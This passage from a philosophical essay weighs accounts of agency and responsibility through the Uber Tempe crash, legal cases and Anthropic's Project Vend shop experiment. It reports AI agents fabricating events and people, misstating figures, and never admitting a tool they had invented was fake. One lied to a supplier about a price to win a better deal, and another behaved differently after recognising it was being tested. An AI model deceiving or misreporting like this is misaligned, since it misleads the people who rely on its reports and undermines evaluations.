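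| 0.2 | A bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | | Turns the wheel, which switches the software off |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. But it discarded the earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Unknown objects had no typical goal, so it treated them as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian while measuring their movement.

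Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking that built up by more than 5 m/s² each second. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software held off braking for one second without alerting the operator. This delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. If the car could still avoid a crash within the limits, the software then braked as hard as they allowed. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

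A rough calculation shows how much depended on these settings. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. Police found that it could slow by about 9 m/s² on that road. The distance it needed to stop was therefore

v² / 2a = 19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

so full braking at that instant might just have stopped it in time. Under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the most the software could have taken off the speed in the remaining 1.2 seconds was

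½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s

or about 8 mph. Even without the one-second delay, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph.

### Decisions made months earlier

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. This system was off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the NTSB also cites a test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

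Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator now had more to do, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she picked up a phone.

People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, a problem researchers call automation complacency. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had a camera in the car that would have shown this, but its managers rarely checked the videos. When they checked between April 2017 and February 2018, they found that 18 operators had broken the rule against using phones. Uber therefore knew that its main safeguard in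 an emergency was unreliable.

Public authorities had also made decisions that mattered. Arizona did not require an application to test a self-driving car on its roads if a person was inside. In Tempe, the median had decorative brickwork that looked like a footpath and led to where Herzberg crossed, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city has since replaced the bricks with rocks.

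The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, and Arizona's weak oversight, as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment. Several changes could have saved Herzberg, so asking what would have prevented the crash doesn't identify a single actor. The NTSB gave most weight to Vasquez, whose job was to prevent it.

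### One conviction

The county where the crash happened had worked with Uber before, so its prosecutors passed the case to another county. In a letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The attorney also recommended further police investigation of Vasquez (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*). Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

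In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports the arguments on both sides. The prosecutor said Vasquez's only job was to watch the road. Her lawyer said Uber should share the blame because putting her in the car alone had made a crash inevitable.

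Accounts still differ on what she was looking at. She told the NTSB she had been using the tablet, but records show she hadn't touched it. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and the NTSB concluded that it was distracting her. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a company phone.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal's online edition, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in that position to respond instantly. An attentive driver wouldn't have had to, because by the NTSB's estimate she would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. I think the harder question is whether it was reasonable to expect one person to stay attentive, shift after shift, to a car that hardly ever needed her.

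### User, designer and artefact

On Davidson's account, Vasquez acted. She looked down on purpose, and this was the same event as taking her eyes off the road, much as emptying the cup was the same event as spilling the coffee. But neither she nor anyone else drove the car into Herzberg.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio developed an account for cases like this in *AI, agency and responsibility* (2019). Their main example is Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which software in diesel cars detected exhaust tests and reduced emissions only during them. Johnson and Verdicchio say the software had causal agency, because it did an essential part of the deceiving, but only the people had intentional agency. They call the combination triadic agency because it involves a user, a designer and an artefact.

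This account attributes the driving in Tempe jointly to Uber's engineers, the people operating the car, and the software. Only the people are responsible, since the software had no intentions. An investigator using this account knows to look among those people for someone who can answer for what happened. Latour's theory offers no such guidance, because it allows a door closer to be an actor in the same sense as a person.

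It's less clear who the user was. Vasquez was in the driver's seat, but she wasn't using the car to get anywhere. Uber was using the car, and her, to collect data for its engineers. If Uber was both user and designer, the account places nearly all the responsibility with the company, but if Vasquez was the user, it divides the responsibility between them. The Volkswagen case is also simpler because the engineers there intended the deception. Nobody at Uber intended the car to hit anyone, so the account can only hold people there responsible for being careless about a risk they could have foreseen.

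### The car as a supervised agent

The philosopher Sven Nyholm goes further and says that the car itself acts. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he argues that a self-driving car pursues a goal using representations of its surroundings, and follows rules as it does so. He calls its agency supervised and deferential, because a person can stop it or take control. The car isn't a responsible agent, since it can't understand criticism or defend what it did. Nyholm compares the people in charge of it to managers, who can be responsible for work that others do.

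On this view, the car hit Herzberg. It acted on a false representation of her, much as Shakey drove to where its model showed a box. An internalist can accept this description because the route, the classifications and the plan for steering around an obstacle were internal states that helped select the car's movements.

Nyholm determines who is responsible by asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it is following, and who can monitor and understand how it works. In Tempe, Vasquez could stop the car, but Uber's engineers had chosen how it should behave and could change the software, and the company held the records from the whole fleet. Under Nyholm's criteria, Vasquez bears some responsibility, but Uber bears more than the criminal courts assigned to it. Being able to stop a machine also matters little without enough warning, and the alert sounded a fifth of a second before the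 impact.

Remote staff can supervise a car with nobody in it. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street and blocked traffic. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that this is right. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requests arrived at about the same time that the staff fell behind, and some cars stood waiting for an answer.

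Nyholm's description fits these cars well, but their deference to people caused the trouble. Stopping to ask a person is a sensible precaution for one car, but when dozens do it at once they can block a city's streets. No remote worker decided to block anything, and the cars were following their instructions. Responsibility for the delay seems to lie mostly with whoever decided how often the cars should ask and how many people should be available to answer, although the power company had created the conditions in which those decisions mattered.

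### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examines how people assign blame after an accident, rather than what agency is. She compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. An operator serves as a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for a system they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and left the pilots to handle a situation they had rarely practised.

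The outcome in Tempe partly fits Elish's idea, since the only person convicted was the one sitting in the car. But Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because she knew that Uber banned phones and would probably have had time to brake if she had been watching. The idea is more useful for explaining what the criminal case left out, such as the decision to remove the second operator.

The NTSB treated Vasquez as only part of the explanation for the crash. In a statement attached to the report, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, used the psychological term "automation complacency" to explain both her inattention and the decision by Uber's management that had left her alone in the car. The company had stopped using a second person partly because the tests were going so well.

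### Can a company act?

So far I have written that Uber decided and knew things. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that such sentences can be literally true. They count an organisation as an agent if it has goals, forms beliefs about its surroundings, and acts on those beliefs to achieve its goals. It can do this even when its beliefs differ from those of most of its members.

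In an invented example, three managers have to decide whether one operator per car is enough. They agree that it is enough only if the tablet makes note-taking easy and one person can be relied on to watch the road.

| | The tablet makes notes easy | One person will watch the road | One operator is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
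| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects what follows from them. The company therefore can't adopt the majority's view on every question if it wants a consistent position. It might vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever follows. It would then send out cars with one operator, although two of its three managers think this is a mistake. The decision would be the company's, and it would result from both the managers' votes and the procedure.

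List and Pettit hold that a group agent is responsible for a choice if the choice matters morally, the group can judge the options, and it controls which one it takes. Uber's self-driving division seems to have met these conditions when it decided to use one operator. A mistake could kill someone, the division's own videos showed operators breaking the phone rule, and nobody else made the decision. On this account, the relevant action is the company's testing of cars with one operator, and the company is responsible for it. Individual managers and operators can still be responsible for their own parts.

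The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, but this is a weak excuse for being unable to judge the risk, since it could have set them up, and did after the crash. List and Pettit make the related point that holding a group responsible can encourage it to become better at judging what it does. Their account is also a kind of internalism on a larger scale, with the organisation as the bounded system and its procedures as the inner workings, so it has the usual problem of where to draw the boundary. For example, Uber's board and its self-driving division might count as one agent or two.

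In a 2021 paper, List extended the comparison to AI systems and suggested that some of them might one day qualify as responsible agents too. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes uses only if developers build them to act as moral agents or someone has agreed in advance to accept liability.

### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page explaining this policy.

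In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

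Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. Customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more trustworthy than another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision didn't need to settle whether a chatbot can act, though it is sometimes cited as if it had. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers couldn't have known whether it was a language model or a set of prepared answers. Either way, he could attribute its words to the airline. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law about companies' pre-programmed tools.

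This supports a modest relational claim. The same words on a hobbyist's website wouldn't have been a statement by Air Canada, so the chatbot's place on the airline's website determined whose statement they were. This doesn't show that being placed there made the chatbot an agent, or that the chatbot couldn't have been one. An employer is normally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, even though the employees themselves act.

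### Ruling out autonomy as a defence

California has turned a similar principle into a statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and how much of the fault belongs to others.

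Under this law, Uber could not have escaped liability for the Tempe crash by saying that the car had acted by itself, but the last exception would still have allowed it to blame Vasquez.

Civil courts can at least divide the fault. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot dropped his phone and looked down for it, and his car killed a young woman and injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. This seems to me a better kind of answer than the Arizona prosecutors could give, since they had to decide separately whether each party was guilty of a crime.

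American courts have also had to decide who is an agent in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, to pursue a claim that Workday was liable for discrimination as the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The agent in that ruling is the company rather than its software, though the judge saw no good reason to treat decisions differently because software had made them.

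None of these cases required a legal definition of an AI agent. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared 11 legal and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding definition of "agentic AI", which they consider a serious gap. In their example, one company publishes a model and another runs it in a loop with access to a live database. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it, and Osmond and Jego argue that this division fails when the deployer has built so much of the system. Their example is a good one, but the Act does cover some such cases, because a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

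Investigators and politicians can also answer the two questions differently. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, attributed the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, to OpenAI's agents and discussed their motives. The US senator who opened an inquiry into the breach directed it at OpenAI.

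## A shop run by a language model: the three accounts on one case

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let its language model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The shop lost money at first and did much better after the developers changed it. The case is useful for comparing the three accounts of agency because each suggests a different diagnosis of the early failures and so a different remedy.

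### The first month

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shopkeeper was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the developers nicknamed it Claudius. Its prompt said that it owned the business, that its task was to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. (The published prompt has a placeholder where the starting balance should be.)

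Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout, and talk on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Its email tool for ordering stock couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without revealing this to Claudius, and its staff also stocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop's full history was too long for the model's input, so Claudius kept notes on things like its balance and expected cash flow.

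Claudius did some of the work well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone wanted and reordered products when they ran low. But the shop's net worth fell over the month, most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and then priced them below what it had paid.

An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

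Customers also talked it into handing out discount codes. It let other people use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

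On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. Eventually it registered that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this explanation, it went back to selling snacks. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode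 or how Claudius recovered.

### New tools and new colleagues

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), appeared in December. The developers had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They added a customer database, a web browser, payment links for collecting money before ordering, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. A person still had to approve every purchase. The developers also prompted Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer who asked for a new product.

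Claudius also got two colleagues. Seymour Cash, an agent acting as chief executive, set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions, and Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, but the agents remained gullible. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. When someone reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

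Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break both versions of the setup in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agents there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Andon Labs has since set harder tests outside the office. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and run them in the real world. One of the businesses listed, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

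### What was Claudius trying to do?

An internalist asks whether stable goals and plans explain the shop's conduct. The prompt gave Claudius the goal of making a profit, and much of its routine work served that goal. But anyone who used the goal to predict its prices would often have been wrong. The hypothesis that it wanted to please whoever was writing to it better explains the cheap cubes and the discounts. Anthropic speculates that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. Yet neither goal explains why Claudius didn't order the Irn-Bru, which would have pleased the customer and made a profit.

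Some of the losses may have come from missing beliefs, because even someone who wants a profit can sell at a loss if she doesn't know what her stock cost. The discounts are harder to explain by missing beliefs, because Claudius had just acknowledged the relevant fact and announced a plan to stop giving them. On Bratman's theory, an intention to stop should have ruled out granting the next customer's request, but Claudius resumed the discounts within days. The announcement therefore looks more like a polite reply than a commitment. To find out whether the plan was active when Claudius next gave a discount, researchers would have to look inside the network, as they did with the rhymes.

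Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven machines at several companies, describes a more extreme case. A customer asked one agent to put a trust score and a business score in every message, and it then seemed to pursue high scores more than profit. It launched a "happy hour" and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It also let a customer buy $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When someone asked whether the happy hour was affordable, the agent calculated that it owed goods worth about $493,345 against revenue of $40, and asked for help. So it could work out the consequences for its profits, but didn't until someone asked.

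An internalist should therefore expect the most improvement from a change that keeps the system acting on its goal from one decision to the next. This could be a better model, or a separate component that stores the targets and checks decisions against them, as the chief executive was meant to do.

### What could it sense, and what could it lose?

An embodied theorist will notice how little Claudius could find out or do without people's help. It couldn't see into the refrigerator, and although it could change prices directly, people had to move every can. Herbert's fingers closed when an object was between them, whereas Claudius had to rely on records and on what customers told it. After the report of thefts, it asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves, although nobody had identified them.

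The blazer episode shows the same problem. A person who wrongly believes she is wearing a red tie can look down to check, but Claudius could only read more text, some of which it had written. The story that ended the episode was also made up.

In one of Andon's deployments, customers wanted refunds. Andon's staff had to make these by hand and didn't respond for a while, and the agent acting as chief executive had no other way to pay anyone. It wrote page after page about a "nuclear payment crisis" and created pointless tasks.

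These limits can't explain all of the model's mistakes, since a human manager could run the shop from another city with a phone and a spreadsheet and would still decline to sell cubes at a loss. But an embodied theorist should expect the most help to come from closer contact with the shop and the market, such as access to current prices and a reliable record of costs and payments.

Enactivists will ask whether anything was at stake for Claudius. The prompt mentioned bankruptcy, but a negative balance wouldn't have damaged the network. After the first month's results, a human shopkeeper might well have lost her job, whereas Claudius got better tools and new branches. It's also unclear who "Claudius" was, because three successive models ran under that name. On the enactive account, there was no self-maintaining individual for whom a loss could be bad, and none of the changes in the second phase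 would provide one.

To raise the stakes, an Andon Labs employee once accused a shopkeeper agent running on GPT-5 of inventing a software tool and warned that the company might replace the system or shut it down. The agent promised to stop using the tool but never admitted that the tool didn't exist. This reply fits the enactive view that such a threat is only more text to a system of this kind, though a single conversation proves little.

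### Customers who wanted cubes

A relational theorist will start with the customers. Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave, and many of its decisions began as their suggestions. The shop lost money on cubes because someone made a joke, colleagues joined in, Claudius went along with them, and it had no rule requiring it to check costs first. If any one of these had been missing, the shop would probably have lost much less.

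Company rules also determined what effect the agents' messages had. Claudius made a job offer, but it had no effect because Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, a member of staff convinced Claudius, without evidence, that many colleagues had backed one proposal. Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to overrule it.

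Some customers of Andon's machines copied the Slack profile of an Andon employee. Because the agent saw only names, they could persuade it to agree to resell Apple MacBooks to them for $5 each. No one received a MacBook because a person had to approve each purchase. Without that rule, the same message from the agent would have committed the company to a large loss. This supports the constitutive claim for particular acts such as hiring and buying. It doesn't show that the agent's ability to find suppliers or compare prices consisted in anyone's acceptance of its authority.

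On this reading, changing the rules and roles should help most, for example by adding a check that every request must pass or by dividing the work more clearly.

### Comparing the predictions

The table sets each prediction beside what Anthropic reported.

| Account | What should help most | What the developers reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internalist | A better model, or a component that holds the agent to its goal | No separate figure for the model; the chief executive was little help and perhaps a hindrance |
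| Embodied | Closer contact with costs, prices and payments | The research tools "helped a lot" |
| Enactive | Nothing on the list would give the agent a stake in the shop | The eagerness to please persisted |
| Relational | Fixed procedures and clear roles | The forced procedure was among the most effective changes; the separate merchandise agent also worked well |

The relational prediction looks best, but the procedure also fits the other two accounts. It required Claudius to consult its research tools, which an embodied theorist would also recommend. An internalist can describe it as a ready-made plan, much like the procedures in PRS, with a customer's request as the condition and the two checks as the body. So the finding that the procedure helped supports all three accounts.

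The chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, is more informative because it disappointed. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which forgo the revenue entirely. It turned down more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Seymour Cash also misstated the remaining gap to its own target in one message, giving $12,287.25 when the other figures in the message work out to $12,350.80.

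Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents running on the same model and sharing its blind spots. An internalist can accept that explanation, since a second copy of an agent with unstable goals has unstable goals too. But the result is awkward for a relational theorist too, because appointing a manager changes the relations in a business. To predict the result, the theorist would have needed to specify beforehand that a manager helps only if its judgement is independent of the shopkeeper's. It is easy to say afterwards that Clothius had the right kind of role and Seymour Cash the wrong kind.

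By late August 2025, some of Andon Labs' agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and one deployment had a chief executive. None had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff, so neither change was enough by itself. Andon also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal could get it to pursue that goal again, as an internalist would hope. But the reminders came from employees and well-meaning customers, so the agent depended on other people to stay focused on its goal.

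### Too many changes at once

This evidence can do little to decide between the accounts, because Project Vend was one business and its developers kept changing it. Anthropic acknowledges that the phases aren't clearly separated and doesn't estimate how much each change added to profit. Customers also grew tired of pressing for deals, so discounts might have fallen without any new procedure. The cubes became more profitable partly because Andon Labs bought a laser engraver.

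The evidence also comes from the company that sells the model and the partner that built the shop. They published many embarrassing details, which makes their account more credible, but they chose which episodes to report and explained those episodes themselves.

A proper comparison would test every combination of a new model, new tools, a chief executive and a procedure, which would require 2⁴ = 16 shops. Testing only the model and the procedure would require four. Anthropic's *Project Deal* came closer to such a design. Claude agents traded employees' belongings in four versions of a marketplace that ran at the same time, and the choice of models differed between versions.

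A smaller experiment could separate two of the explanations for the procedure. In one shop, the agent's prompt would forbid sales below cost. In another, the checkout software would block them. If the first shop avoided these sales as reliably as the second, even when customers pushed for discounts, an internalist could reasonably say that the agent had adopted the rule as its own. If only the second shop avoided them, the rule built into the checkout would explain the result.

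### The simulated shop

Andon Labs also tests models on a simulated vending business, where the tools and rules stay the same and only the model changes. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. A model might forget an order or misread a delivery schedule, then get stuck in a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures weren't clearly linked to when the model reached its input limit, so limited memory probably wasn't the main cause.

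The current version is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It pays $2 a day for its location, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers can demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

The scores below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) and from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (15 November 2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

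| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

When the shop is the same, the choice of model makes a large difference to the results, as an internalist would expect. Andon Labs notes that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding low prices. Still, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly four times the top score.

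The benchmark is a poor test of the other accounts. Software moves the simulated stock, so an agent never has to wait for somebody to fill a shelf. The rules are also the same for every model, so the scores can't show how much those rules matter.

The runs give better evidence of purposeful conduct than the office shop did. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda. It had asked for a price of $1.00 and failed to get it, but it told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the rival matched that price. Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the model's input or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. So the model had the real price available and gave a false one that got it a better deal, which is much closer to carrying out a plan than anything Claudius did with its discounts.

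Opus 5.5 also refused to give customers refunds, whereas Claudius could hardly refuse anything. This difference could be due as much to the instructions and the customers as to firmer goals in newer Claude models. Under the benchmark's prompt, only the bank balance counts, and the benchmark's customers are simulated.

Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth for a different reason. 新智元, citing a post by Andon Labs, reports that the model recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. It thought a supplier's closure was a set-up and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon thinks this caution only partly explains the result, since the model also bargained weakly and lost track of things. Even in a simulation, other people influenced Fable 5.2, because it was partly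 responding to what it believed the testers were doing.
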